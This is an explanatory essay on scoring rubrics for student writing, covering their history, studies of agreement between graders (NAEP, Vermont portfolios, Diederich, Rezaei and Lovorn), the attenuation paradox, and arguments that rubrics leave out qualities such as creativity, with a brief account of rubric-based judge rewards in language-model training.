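# What educational assessment learned about rubrics narrowing the work they grade

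## How a rubric turns writing into a score

A rubric is a written scoring guide. It lists criteria, which are the qualities a grader must judge, such as organization, and describes what earns each score. Schools and examination boards use rubrics for essays and other work that has no answer key, mainly so that a student's grade does not depend on who reads the essay. Students can also write with the rubric beside them, and teachers can plan lessons around it, so teachers have argued for more than a century over whether a guide that makes graders agree also makes the graded work alike.

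### One paragraph, scored twice

In 1998 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government program that tests samples of students, asked twelfth graders whether they would register to vote. In the prompt, one friend calls voting a responsibility and another doubts that a single vote changes anything. The student has to take a side and persuade the friend who disagrees. *Scoring of Twelfth-Grade Persuasive Writing* (NAEPfacts, 2000) includes a one-paragraph answer in favor of voting whose main argument is arithmetic. The writer imagines a measure that passes 50 to 49 because the writer and the doubtful friend, who both oppose it, never registered. Their votes would have defeated it 51 to 50. The spelling is poor ("defenatly", "diffrence"), the writer jumps between claims, and the example takes two votes to change the result, though it was meant to show that one vote can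 matter.

Analytic scoring means scoring each criterion separately and then adding up the results. ACT, which runs a US college entrance exam, scores essays this way on four criteria. On the paper version of the test, two graders each give every criterion a score from 1 to 6, and ACT brings in a third if the two differ by more than one point. ACT's full rubric describes each level of each criterion separately, with 24 descriptions in all. Suppose two graders apply it to the voting paragraph.

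| Criterion | What the grader must decide | Grader A | Grader B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and Analysis | Is the thesis clear (4), or only somewhat clear (3)? | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Development and Support | Does the arithmetic make the case adequately (4), or is it simplistic or imprecise (3)? | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Organization | Do most ideas sit in logical groups (3), or is the grouping inconsistent (2)? | 2 | 2 | 4 |
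| Language Use | Do the errors sometimes impede understanding (2), or generally not (3)? | 2 | 2 | 4 |

ACT averages the four sums and rounds the result. The average here is (6 + 7 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 5.25, so the paragraph scores 5 on a scale from 2 to 12. Giving every criterion the same weight is a choice. If ideas and development each counted double, the same eight judgments would average 34 / 6, or about 5.7, and the paragraph would score 6.

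Leaving the weights to individual graders is risky for the same reason. Brimi, in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, trained 90 high school teachers on the same set of writing traits and then told them to choose their own point values for each trait. The 73 teachers who graded on a 100-point scale gave the same student paper scores from 50 to 96. Differences in weights may not explain all of that spread, since the teachers may also have disagreed about the traits themselves.

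Holistic scoring means giving the piece one overall score. The NAEP graders worked this way, with six levels running from "Unsatisfactory" to "Excellent", and they put the voting paragraph at level 3, "Uneven", as they did 30 percent of the answers to that prompt. An analytic grader makes four decisions, while a holistic grader decides only which description fits the whole piece best. To do that, the holistic grader still has to judge, while reading, how much bad spelling a good example excuses, which analytic scoring settles openly with its weights. NAEP's level 3 description covers essays with uneven support, patchy organization or errors that sometimes get in the way, and one of these faults can be enough. Two essays can therefore earn a 3 for opposite reasons, and nobody can tell which from the score.

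NAEP's instructions also show how a rubric produces agreement. According to NAEPfacts, graders had to "ignore their personal standards of what constitutes good writing" and adopt the criteria in the guide. A grader who liked the arithmetic and did not care about spelling still had to score as if spelling mattered.

Primary-trait scoring is narrower than either method. The grader judges how well the student handles the specific task, so if the topic is adventure movies, an essay that never discusses them scores low however well it reads. Rubrics can also be general or task-specific. A general rubric fits a family of tasks, and NAEP used one guide for all its twelfth-grade persuasive topics. A task-specific rubric for the voting prompt might list the arguments that a good answer should contain. Showing students that list beforehand would give away the answers, but teachers can hand out a general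 rubric, which makes it useful for teaching and also lets it directly influence what students write.

### Reliability and validity

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different graders' scores for the same work agree. A reliability figure means little unless readers know how it was calculated, because some measures are stricter than others. If one grader always scores a point below another, the two never give the same score, but they rank the essays in the same order and their scores correlate perfectly. None of these one-point differences would require a third grader under ACT's rule.

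Validity is how well a score supports the conclusions that people draw from it. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and what they do as a result, not to the test itself. A 3 may be a fair score for the voting paragraph but poor grounds for concluding that its author cannot write. Reliability is necessary for validity, because a score that changes with the grader cannot support much of a conclusion. It is far from sufficient, though, since graders who simply counted the words in each essay would agree almost perfectly.

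Messick named two threats to validity and thought both were present in every assessment. Both concern the construct, which is the ability the test's makers want to measure.

Construct underrepresentation means that a score leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. Most of the NAEP students had 25 minutes per topic, with no dictionary and no time set aside for revising. Revision is a large part of writing, but a score from such a test contains almost no information about it.

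Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores that come from something other than the ability being tested, such as typing skill. Applebee (2007), in *Issues in Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, notes that students tend to write more on a computer than by hand, and that graders tend to rate longer pieces more highly. A student who types poorly may lose marks on a computer-based test for reasons that have little to do with writing.

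What counts as irrelevant depends on how one defines the construct, and Messick admitted that this is contentious. The misspellings in the voting paragraph are evidence if it is a test of written English, but if it is a test of argument, marking it down for them makes the score a worse measure of argument. Rubric writers settle such questions by listing some criteria and omitting others, often without arguing for the choice.

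### Where scoring guides came from

Rubrics were supposed to fix disagreement between markers, which came to light in 1912 when the researchers Starch and Elliott had teachers mark the same English examination scripts and got widely different marks. They expected closer agreement in mathematics but found less. Meadows and Billington report that the two researchers suggested this was partly because some teachers took a script's untidy appearance into account and others ignored it.

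In the same year Milo Hillegas of Teachers College, Columbia University, published a scale for grading compositions. It consisted of ten sample compositions, each with a value, and had no criteria. A teacher graded a new composition by finding the sample closest to it in merit. The values came from expert judges. Thorndike explained in *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale* that two samples are one unit apart when 75 judges out of 100 put the better one first. His own data show how much judges differed. Of 160 members of a conference of English teachers, more than a quarter ranked a college freshman's paragraph above one by Washington Irving, while a few ranked it below one of the weakest high school specimens in the set.

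*The Hillegas Scale*, published in the English Leaflet in January 1913, reports the results of a trial in Newton, Massachusetts. Fifteen teachers gave 50 compositions marks out of 100, then graded them again three weeks later with the scale in front of them. The average gap between the highest and lowest mark for a composition fell from 58 points to 44. This modest improvement may not be due entirely to the scale, because the teachers had discussed the exercise between the two rounds.

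The journal's editor doubted that agreement was so valuable, because a student who moves between teachers with opposite tastes may learn something from each. He also thought it impossible to fit imagination, individuality and original phrasing to a fixed standard.

Ballou (1914), in *Scales for the Measurement of English Compositions*, tried to answer the Newton teachers' complaints with new scales, one for each of four kinds of writing. He had teachers write out the merits and defects of every sample, because two teachers can both give a composition 80 percent and have quite different qualities in mind. These written descriptions made the scales begin to look like rubrics.

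Testing specialists still distrusted essays. Huot's *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study* describes how the College Board, which ran the main US college entrance tests, dropped essay testing in 1941 under wartime pressure to get students through quickly. In the 1950s and 1960s, much writing assessment consisted of multiple-choice questions about grammar and usage. ASCD's *A Guide to Standardized Writing Assessment* says these tests are cheap to score and correlate broadly with writing ability. But they are an extreme case of underrepresentation, because the student never has to write anything.

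Essays came back once researchers found ways to score them consistently. By 1961, Paul Diederich and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, had reduced graders' judgments to five broad categories. In 1966 Godshalk, Swineford and Coffman published the procedure behind modern holistic scoring. Graders first discussed sample papers until they agreed on the scores, and then four of them read each essay and rated it high, average or low. The book chapter *What Is Old Is New Again* puts the resulting reliability above 0.7, where 1 is perfect, and adds that the four readings were later cut to two because of cost. Large testing programs began adding essay sections in the 1970s. English teachers had protested loudly against writing tests that involved no writing, but Huot points out that they played no major part in designing the replacement. Measurement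 specialists designed it, and they wanted reliable scores from holistic scoring, just as they had from multiple choice.

### Three claims about narrowing

People who say that rubrics narrow writing may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

People who say rubrics narrow writing may mean that rubrics narrow what graders score. The Leaflet editor made this complaint about imagination and phrasing. In a weak form, the claim is true almost by definition, because a grader who sticks to four criteria ignores a fifth. The interesting dispute is over how much of good writing the criteria leave out. Even if they leave out a great deal, that doesn't show that rubrics change how students write. If students had never heard of the rubric, their essays would be just as varied, however narrowly graders scored them.

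They may mean that rubrics narrow what teachers teach. Applebee observes that curriculum tends to narrow around the types of writing that a test covers, but this is evidence about tests more than about rubrics. If a state examines only persuasive essays, teachers have a reason to stop teaching story writing whether graders use an analytic rubric, a holistic scale or no written guide at all. To blame the rubric, a study would have to separate its effect from the effects of the task and the stakes.

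Or they may mean that rubrics narrow what students write, making their essays more alike. Ballou records an early version of this fear. His Newton group had prepared another scale, for compositions in which pupils reproduce something they have read, but the teachers decided not to publish it. Such compositions already suffered from slavish repetition of words and ideas, and the teachers thought a published standard would encourage it. Nobody tested this prediction. A test would need a comparison with similar students writing on the same topic without the rubric, because essays can be alike for other reasons. Thousands of teenagers who have 25 minutes to answer the same question about voting will often repeat each other under any scoring system.

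### The machine-learning terms

Software now does some of this grading. When students take the ACT writing test online, an engine trained on tens of thousands of human-scored essays grades their work, and people score the essays that the engine scores with low confidence. AI developers also use rubric scores to train the writer itself, a language model, which is a program that generates text piece by piece by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. A model first learns from an enormous body of existing text, and post-training then shapes how it answers people. One common method of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more probable. Researchers call the model in training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution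 over all the answers it could give. When a policy's answers grow more alike, the probability gathers on fewer kinds of answer. The reward can come from a simple check, such as whether a sum is right, but an essay allows no such check, so developers often have a second language model, the judge, grade the answer. If the judge works from a rubric, its verdicts on the separate criteria combine into the reward.

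## How much rubrics raise agreement between raters

Without a shared guide, educated readers disagree widely about student writing. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton asked 53 distinguished readers to grade 300 papers by college freshmen, with nine possible grades. Every paper got at least five different grades, and 94 percent got at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 0 means no linear relationship between their grades and 1 means a perfect one.

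The researchers were looking for disagreement, so they chose English teachers, social and natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and did not try to control how they graded. More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. In the rest, the researchers found substantial agreement about which papers were better, along with five "schools of thought", or groups of readers with similar standards. A written guide could plausibly settle differences between the schools, because it can specify how much spelling should count. It is less clear how a guide would help a reader who would give the same paper a different grade a week later.

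An earlier study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), found considerable agreement among 20 readers of 38 essays, and only three weak groupings that might have been due to chance. Diederich's readers came from a mix of professions, which may partly explain why they agreed less. Readers in each of his fields agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so agreement among a panel of English teachers alone might have been somewhat higher than 0.31.

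### More readers and more essays

One way to get a steadier grade needs no rubric at all. Several people read each essay, and the school averages their grades. If one reader is harsh about commas and another is in a generous mood, their errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the gain. If single readers correlate at r, the average of k readers has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

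With Diederich's r of 0.31, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of two readers' average score at 0.62 / 1.31, or about 0.47, and that of five readers at 1.55 / 2.24, or about 0.69. Reaching 0.8 would take nine readers. The formula assumes that the readers' errors are independent. If long essays impress all of them, averaging doesn't remove that bias, and the formula counts it as agreement.

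Godshalk, Swineford and Coffman (1966), in *The measurement of writing ability*, also pooled several readings of each essay. *What Is Old Is New Again* gives a reliability above 0.7 for holistic scoring with four readings. That figure can't be compared directly with Diederich's 0.31, which describes single readers, because four readings together reach 0.7 even if single readers correlate at only 0.37. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from the number of readings rather than from the discussion of sample papers beforehand. By the same arithmetic, testing programs that cut the four readings to two would have lowered the reliability from 0.7 to about 0.54.

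The three researchers also pooled several essays by each student, because students are inconsistent too. Someone who argues well about voting may have little to say about adventure movies. Coffman (1966), in *On the Validity of Essay Tests of Achievement*, therefore estimated reading reliability and score reliability separately. Reading reliability is whether new readers would give the same essays the same scores, and score reliability is whether the student would get the same score on new essays. A rubric can help mainly with reading reliability.

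### Ways to count agreement

Studies of rubrics report agreement in several ways, and the choice can make the same grading look good or bad.

Exact agreement is the share of essays to which two graders give the same score. Adjacent agreement also counts scores one point apart, which makes it easy to achieve. On a four-point scale, two graders who picked scores at random would match 25 percent of the time and land within a point of each other 62.5 percent of the time. On a six-point scale, the figures are about 17 and 44 percent. A testing program can therefore raise its agreement rate just by shortening the scale.

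Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It divides the agreement that graders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Suppose two graders agree on 70 percent of essays, and that random pairing of their scores would produce 40 percent agreement. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.5.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. In 1992 Vermont had teachers score portfolios, which are collections of a student's work from the year. On one criterion for eighth-grade mathematics, two graders gave the same score to 89 percent of the portfolios. But almost every portfolio got the lowest score. In *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program*, Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues (1993) calculated that random pairing would have produced 85 percent agreement,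 which makes kappa about 0.27.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each one by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the average penalty if scores were paired at random. Suppose random pairing would give an average penalty of 1.5 for the graders who agree on 70 percent of essays. If their other scores are all one point apart, the average penalty is 0.3 and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.3 / 1.5, or 0.8. If they are all two points apart, the average penalty is 1.2 and weighted kappa is 0.2. Ordinary kappa is 0.5 in both cases.

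The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the essays. One version ignores consistent harshness, while another counts it as error. Suppose one grader always scores exactly a point below another, and each grader's scores have a variance of 1. The first version gives 1. In the second, the gap between the graders adds 0.5 to the variance, so the result is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Harshness matters little when one teacher ranks a whole class, but a lot when two students with different graders compete for the same place.

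### What the reviews found

*A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) covers 20 studies, few of which reported reliability. The results that were reported vary widely. In one study, two graders scored 100 student speeches with an intraclass correlation of 0.96, but both had also written the study and may have understood the criteria unusually well. In another, a professor's assessments of student portfolios agreed with the students' own 75 percent of the time. In a third, 25 graders scored 75 pieces of student work on information literacy and reached a kappa of only 0.41, well below the 0.70 considered acceptable.

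The review gives 70 percent agreement as the typical threshold for acceptable reliability. That threshold is too loose to mean much by itself, since 70 percent agreement can correspond to a kappa of 0.5, or lower if the graders favor a single score. A bigger problem with using these studies as evidence for rubrics is that, as the review describes them, none had graders score the same work without a rubric. They measured how much graders agreed when using a rubric, but not how much the rubric raised their agreement.

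Papers on both sides of the argument cite a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, which Brookhart and Chen updated in 2015. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, cite it for the claim that teachers grade more reliably with a rubric, and for the finding that graders agree better with their own earlier scores than with other people's. The Swedish article *Samsyn eller samstämmighet* (roughly, "shared outlook or matching judgments") cites it for the finding that low agreement often persists even when teachers have detailed scoring instructions.

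Both claims can be true, because a rubric may raise agreement but still leave it poor. The Swedish article adds that teachers can agree on which criteria to use and how to apply them, yet reach different verdicts. Brimi's teachers, who trained on the same traits but weighted them as they pleased, are an example.

### A rubric that made agreement worse

Rezaei and Lovorn compared grading with and without a rubric, which most studies don't do, and the rubric did badly. They wrote two essays answering a question about economic globalization. One was polished but did not properly answer the question, while the other answered every part of it but contained 20 deliberate errors in spelling, grammar and structure. Education students (many of them new teachers) and business students each graded one essay out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. The rubric gave only 10 of the 100 points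 to mechanics, which covers spelling and grammar.

| Graders | Essay | Average without rubric | Average with rubric | Standard deviation without | Standard deviation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Polished, wrong | 79.6 | 68.0 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| Education | Correct, with errors | 72.8 | 58.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Business | Polished, wrong | 67.8 | 58.4 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Business | Correct, with errors | 73.1 | 59.2 | 12.6 | 14.9 |

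The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, rose in all four groups. The rubric also did not stop surface features from swaying the graders. On average they gave the polished essay 8.65 points out of 15 for citing its sources, although it cited none. They also gave it more points than the correct essay for understanding the argument, where spelling should have been irrelevant. Rezaei and Lovorn conclude that the graders followed their overall impression rather than the rubric.

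The averages look even worse for the rubric, which shifted them in both groups away from the correct essay and toward the polished one. Among the business students, the correct essay led by about 5 points without the rubric and by less than 1 point with it. Among the education students, the polished essay's lead grew from about 7 points to 9.5. These shifts are small compared with the spread of the scores.

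Several problems limit how far this result generalizes. Almost none of the participants had training on this rubric. All of them graded without it first, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of reading the essay twice. Because each person graded only one essay, the experiment cannot show whether a rubric helps people rank essays, which is what a correlation would measure. Some of the agreement without a rubric may also have come from convention, if people marking out of 100 tend to put any passable essay in the 70s. Adding up five separate scores would break that habit. The paper also reports 326 participants, but its groups add up to 336. Still, these problems don't easily explain why participants gave points for citations that did not exist.

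### Vermont's portfolios

Vermont's program was a larger test, with real students and teachers. Graders scored fourth- and eighth-grade students' writing on five criteria, each with four levels. In 1992, two graders gave a student's best piece the same score on a criterion slightly less than half the time. The average correlation between graders was between 0.34 and 0.43, barely better than among Diederich's readers, who had no common guide. The correlation was lowest for "voice", at 0.28 for most of the fourth-grade portfolio, and highest for "usage", at 0.57 for the same part of the eighth-grade portfolio.

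The state also gave a writing test in which every student answered the same prompt. Graders scored this on five criteria too, and their scores correlated at 0.75 in fourth grade and 0.67 in eighth. Koretz and colleagues think the variety of tasks in the portfolios may explain part of the gap. When everyone answers one prompt, trainers can show graders sample answers to that prompt. Portfolio graders have to apply general criteria to whatever work the students put in, and they may apply them differently. Training probably contributed too. Many of the writing teachers had reportedly learned that coming within one point was "close enough", which random scoring on a four-point scale would do most of the time.

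For 1993 the state brought all scoring to a single site. Twice a day, graders scored pieces that already had agreed scores and then discussed their disagreements. *The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year* (Koretz, Klein and colleagues, 1993) compared the two years using total scores that combined all the criteria.

| Portfolio | Correlation between graders, 1992 | Correlation between graders, 1993 |
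|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Writing, grade 4 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Writing, grade 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Agreement between raters improved a great deal in mathematics but hardly at all in writing. It should have improved more in writing if the graders had lacked only careful training and supervision. RAND, the research organization that evaluated the program, suggested more conventional types of task and simpler rubrics, perhaps a different one for each genre, in its summary of the report *The reliability of Vermont portfolio scores in the 1992-93 school year* (1994).

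Because errors cancel over thousands of students, the state's average writing scores in 1992 were accurate to within a tenth of a point. Teachers did not favor their own students, since their average scores were virtually the same as those of outside graders. But scores this unreliable are a poor basis for judging a particular child or school. Random errors also push too many students toward the extremes of the distribution. On one fourth-grade mathematics criterion, 17 percent of students received a 2, and Koretz and colleagues estimated that the true figure was about 8 percent. Education Week (1995) reported that after seven years of development, the writing portfolios had only recently begun to produce scores reliable enough to publish below the state level.

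### What the rubric adds by itself

Testing programs usually introduce a rubric along with training, sample essays, a short scale and a fixed task, any of which could produce the agreement that people credit to the rubric.

The evidence for training raters is better than the evidence for rubrics alone. Reddy and Andrade describe a medical assessment in which graders scored graduates' notes on patients. In a pilot, disagreement between graders accounted for 76 percent of the variance in scores. After the organizers doubled the length of the training, the figure fell to 12 percent. The graders had a rubric both times, so having one cannot explain the improvement. However, Rezaei and Lovorn point to research suggesting that the effects of training may fade soon after the session. Experience is not a reliable substitute for training either. In *How Raters Differ*, Sollerman had six experienced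 teachers use shared rubrics to score 74 students on spoken mathematics, and they seldom gave exactly the same score. Some of the differences were systematic, so averaging over students would not remove them.

Sample essays may raise agreement even without criteria. The Hillegas scale had no criteria, but the Newton teachers' marks were still somewhat closer together when they used it.

Splitting a grade into criteria raises agreement between raters less than one might expect. In Vermont, graders' scores for most of the fourth-grade writing portfolio correlated at 0.34 on the average criterion. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the total of the five criteria would have reached 0.72 if they had worked like five independent readers. It reached 0.45, about what one and a half readers would give. This is probably because a grader who likes a piece of writing tends to score it generously on everything,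 so the five scores largely repeat one opinion. Rezaei and Lovorn's graders, for example, gave points for citations the writing didn't contain. A second reader would have raised 0.34 to about 0.51, more than the four extra criteria did.

Giving all students the same task may raise agreement between raters more than a rubric does, if the gap between Vermont's portfolios and its common writing test is a guide. In *Interrater reliability without external control*, Lind Pantzare recommends both tighter tasks and more closely specified rubrics to raise agreement, but warns that constraining the task can damage validity. Vermont had chosen portfolios partly to preserve local variety in teaching, and that variety probably made them harder to score.

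## What a rubric leaves out when raters agree

A testing program can also raise agreement by changing what it asks graders to judge. Anyone who tries out a draft rubric on real essays soon learns which criteria graders disagree about. They rarely disagree about spelling, because they can count the same mistakes, but they often disagree about originality, because whether an idea seems fresh depends on what the grader has already read. Vermont's graders, for instance, agreed most about usage and least about voice. If agreement is the main target, the obvious fix is to define the disputed criterion more narrowly, give it fewer points or cut it.

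Some contested qualities are missing even from the draft rubric. In *Textual Criteria*, Broad (2003) reports a complaint from the assessment writer Grant Wiggins, who had great difficulty persuading groups of English teachers to put "interesting" on their rubrics. Wiggins found this ironic, since the point of formal writing is to move a reader.

Rubrics do sometimes keep contested qualities. In *To Tell the Truth* (2003), Broad traces the standard rubric back to the five categories that Diederich and colleagues drew from their readers' comments: ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. Flavor covered style, interest and sincerity, so the ancestor of the modern rubric included the sort of quality that Wiggins could not get teachers to list. Vermont's rubric included voice. Programs can resist the pressure to drop such criteria, but keeping them makes scoring less reliable.

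### When dropping creativity makes sense

Cutting a criterion that graders can't score consistently may be sensible. Suppose an essay's quality is the sum of its form and its creativity, which are independent and vary equally from essay to essay. A single reader's score has a reliability of 0.8 for form and 0.2 for creativity, so real differences between essays account for 80 percent of the variation in form scores and 20 percent of the variation in creativity scores. The rest is random error.

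If form and creativity each have a variance of 1, a single reader's reliability of 0.8 on form implies an error variance of 0.25 (1 / 1.25 = 0.8), and a reliability of 0.2 on creativity implies an error variance of 4 (1 / 5 = 0.2). Averaging k readers divides both error variances by k. If readers score both criteria, the sum of the two scores has a reliability R of 2 / (2 + 4.25/k), and its correlation with quality is √R. If they score only form, R is higher, at 1 / (1 + 0.25/k), but form accounts for only half of the variation in quality, so the correlation with quality is √(R/2).

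| Readers | Reliability, form only | Correlation with quality, form only | Reliability, both | Correlation with quality, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

With one reader, form alone tracks quality better, because the creativity score adds more noise than information. With two readers, the rubric that includes creativity tracks quality slightly better, and with ten it does much better. The form-only score cannot exceed 0.71, however many people read the essay, yet its reliability is higher in every row. A program that chooses the more reliable rubric will therefore drop creativity even when it has ten readers, which is when it loses the most by doing so.

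Even with one reader, giving the creativity score a quarter of the weight of the form score is better than dropping it. The total then correlates with quality at 0.71, which is higher than both rubrics in the first row and the same as form alone would achieve with unlimited readers. But choosing the right weight requires knowing how reliable each score is, and a classroom teacher is unlikely to know that.

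Extra readers would help, but reading takes a lot of time. Martins (2008), in *Scoring Rubrics and the Material Conditions of Our Relations with Students*, describes a California campus where a part-time writing teacher who took on a fifth class would have 135 students. He quotes a figure of 20 to 40 minutes per paper from earlier research, so reading one assignment once would take 45 to 90 hours. Martins thinks that such working conditions drive teachers to rubrics, and that teachers would do better to redesign their rubrics than to give them up.

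The example also assumes that every essay has a true level of creativity and that readers' scores differ from it only by random error. If half the readers love wordplay and half hate it, averaging their scores gives a playful essay a middling mark that none of them thinks it deserves.

### Loevinger's paradox

Test theorists met a related problem decades before Broad and Martins argued about rubrics. Random error in a test score weakens, or attenuates, its correlation with everything else, so reducing the error, which makes the test more reliable, ought to make it more valid too. In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger called it the "attenuation paradox" when raising reliability makes a test less valid.

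*What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) explains the paradox with an argument Tucker published in 1946. If a test's questions were all equally hard and perfectly reliable, they would correlate perfectly, and anyone who could answer one could answer them all. Everyone would score either zero or full marks, so fifty questions would reveal no more about a student than one would.

The loss can be large. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and half the students can answer each question. The perfectly reliable test only splits the students into a top and a bottom half, and its scores correlate with ability at 0.80. Under the kind of model Tucker used, a test of 50 equally hard but much less consistent questions, any two of which correlate at only 0.16, has a lower reliability of about 0.91. But its scores correlate with ability at about 0.95, because students get many different scores.

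Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure here because it assumes a straight-line relationship. With a measure that allows for curves, the paradox shrinks but does not vanish. Lord also thought that people greatly exaggerated how often the paradox affects real tests, and that a test should be judged by how well it supports a particular decision about a particular student. The last point is a good one, because the test with two possible scores is perfect for a college that only wants to know who is in the top half.

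Other specialists did not pursue the problem. According to Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Tucker accepted the paradox in theory but still thought it safer for reliabilities to be too high than too low. Gulliksen had noticed the problem in 1945 but left it out of his 1950 textbook.

The form-only rubric loses validity because it ignores half of quality. Tucker's test loses validity because its questions repeat one another, even though every question measures the right ability. A rubric's criteria can repeat one another too.

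### How the grid distorts scores

Most analytic rubrics are grids, with a row for each criterion and the same number of levels in every row. In a 2014 *Educational Researcher* paper, Humphry and Heldsinger argued that this layout itself distorts scores. They studied a state writing test in Western Australia, in which graders scored about 87,000 students' stories on nine criteria, most of which had the same range of scores.

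The total scores bunched around 9, 18 and 27, which are the totals for a student who gets 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion. About 55 percent of students had the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. In effect, the rubric sorted the students into three groups. The same students' reading and mathematics scores did not bunch this way.

The usual explanation is a halo effect, in which a grader's general impression of a piece influences every score. To test this, Humphry and Heldsinger had nine graders assess each story, with each grader scoring a single criterion without seeing the other scores, but the pattern persisted. Some of the descriptions also overlapped. A story with a beginning and a complication almost automatically contains two related ideas, so it earned credit twice. They then rewrote the overlapping descriptions, which helped only modestly.

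Finally, the testing team rebuilt the rubric from about 100 sample stories, giving each criterion as many levels as they could tell apart. Vocabulary got seven and paragraphing got three. The bunching had appeared five years in a row, but was absent for the next three.

This is strong evidence that the old rubric caused the bunching, but weaker evidence that the equal number of levels did, because the team also rewrote the descriptions when they changed the number of levels. The experiment with nine graders doesn't entirely rule out a halo effect, because nine people who each score a story by general impression will also tend to give it similar scores. Humphry and Heldsinger themselves suggest that graders fall back on an overall judgment when a criterion has more levels than they can distinguish.

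The old rubric still had slightly higher internal reliability, a measure of how consistently the criteria rank students, at about 0.96 compared with 0.94 for the new one. Repetition made its scores less informative but also made them look more reliable, much as in Tucker's argument. Vermont's writing rubric had four levels for every criterion, so its layout may be another reason why its five scores gave so little more information than one.

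### What readers value without a rubric

To find out what rubrics omit, Broad studied a program that didn't use them. *Studying Rubric-Free Assessment at City University* (2003) describes how instructors at a large Midwestern university (the name is invented) decided whether first-year students' writing portfolios should pass. They voted on sample essays in large meetings, then discussed borderline students in groups of three. Broad analyzed more than 700 pages of notes, transcripts and program documents from the early 1990s.

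*Textual Criteria* lists 89 kinds of criteria that came up. Of these, 46 concern the text, compared with five in the California State University guide that Broad quotes and admires for its clarity. The other 43 concern matters such as relations among the evaluators, attendance and whether the student handed the work in late, so citing all 89 would overstate the case against rubrics.

The group of qualities Broad labels "Interesting/Lively/Creative" was the second most discussed among those that readers have to experience and cannot simply point to, and it came up in 18 of the 27 transcripts. Even without a rubric, though, instructors spent far more time on mechanics, with 1,571 lines of transcript against 389 for this group.

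Two of the sample essays brought these values into conflict. "Gramma Sally" was full of errors and poorly focused, but readers agreed that it was highly interesting. It got 24 votes to pass and 26 to fail, with instructors split over how much its interest should excuse. "Pops" was clean and competent, though many readers found it pat, and it passed by 45 votes to 6. A rubric could settle the disagreement over "Gramma Sally" by fixing how much each quality counts. It could not so easily settle a dispute over "Pops", in which some readers called passages clichéd that the program's director admired as understated. Administrators had picked the essays to provoke discussion, so the votes don't show how common such conflicts are.

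Broad argues in *To Tell the Truth* that when a rubric narrows what graders consider, they judge students by different values from the ones their teachers taught, and that when it fails to do so, it misrepresents how the grading works. He grants that rubrics made essay tests respectable and affordable, and made graders accountable to stated values, but he thinks the time for rubrics has passed.

The first half of the dilemma is less troubling if some of those values shouldn't affect a grade. One City University instructor had let her own students revise more than the rules allowed. Instructors in that position sometimes compensated by holding their own students to a higher standard than other instructors' students. A rubric that removed this influence would have made the grades fairer. Still, Broad shows that an ordinary five-item guide leaves out qualities that experienced readers discuss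 at length and sometimes use to decide whether a student passes. Because none of the instructors had a rubric, his study can't show how much of this they would have ignored if given one.

Adding more criteria may not solve the problem. Sadler, in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), points out that teachers sometimes judge a piece of work brilliant even though it is not outstanding on every criterion, and sometimes judge work mediocre as a whole even though it scores high on all of them. The criteria also overlap, so graders cannot cleanly separate them. Which criteria matter depends on the piece, and a grader may not notice that a quality matters until an essay has it, so no list written in advance can include every relevant quality. Sadler's alternative is for graders to judge the whole work and then explain the judgment with whatever criteria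 are relevant. This is a persuasive account of how good readers read, but it gives a student little to appeal to if two good readers disagree.

### Can a score be valid if readers disagree?

Pamela Moss took on that difficulty in *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* (1994) and answered the title's question with a qualified yes. She argued that agreement between independent readers is only one way to justify a judgment. Members of a university committee choosing a new colleague read the files, argue, and try to reach a decision that accounts for all the evidence, rather than scoring the candidates separately and calculating a correlation. When they disagree, they have a reason to look again. On this view, a program that insists on independent agreement will tend to favor simple, standardized tasks, because readers agree about those most easily. In *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio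 Assessment* (2004), Schutz and Moss call it a central dilemma that the richer a portfolio is, the harder it is to get acceptable agreement about it.

Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that whether there can be validity without reliability depends on what reliability means. There can be if it means a particular statistic, such as the correlation between raters, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion. A conclusion drawn from bad evidence isn't valid even if it happens to be right. Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, likewise blamed inconsistent definitions of reliability for unnecessary controversy.

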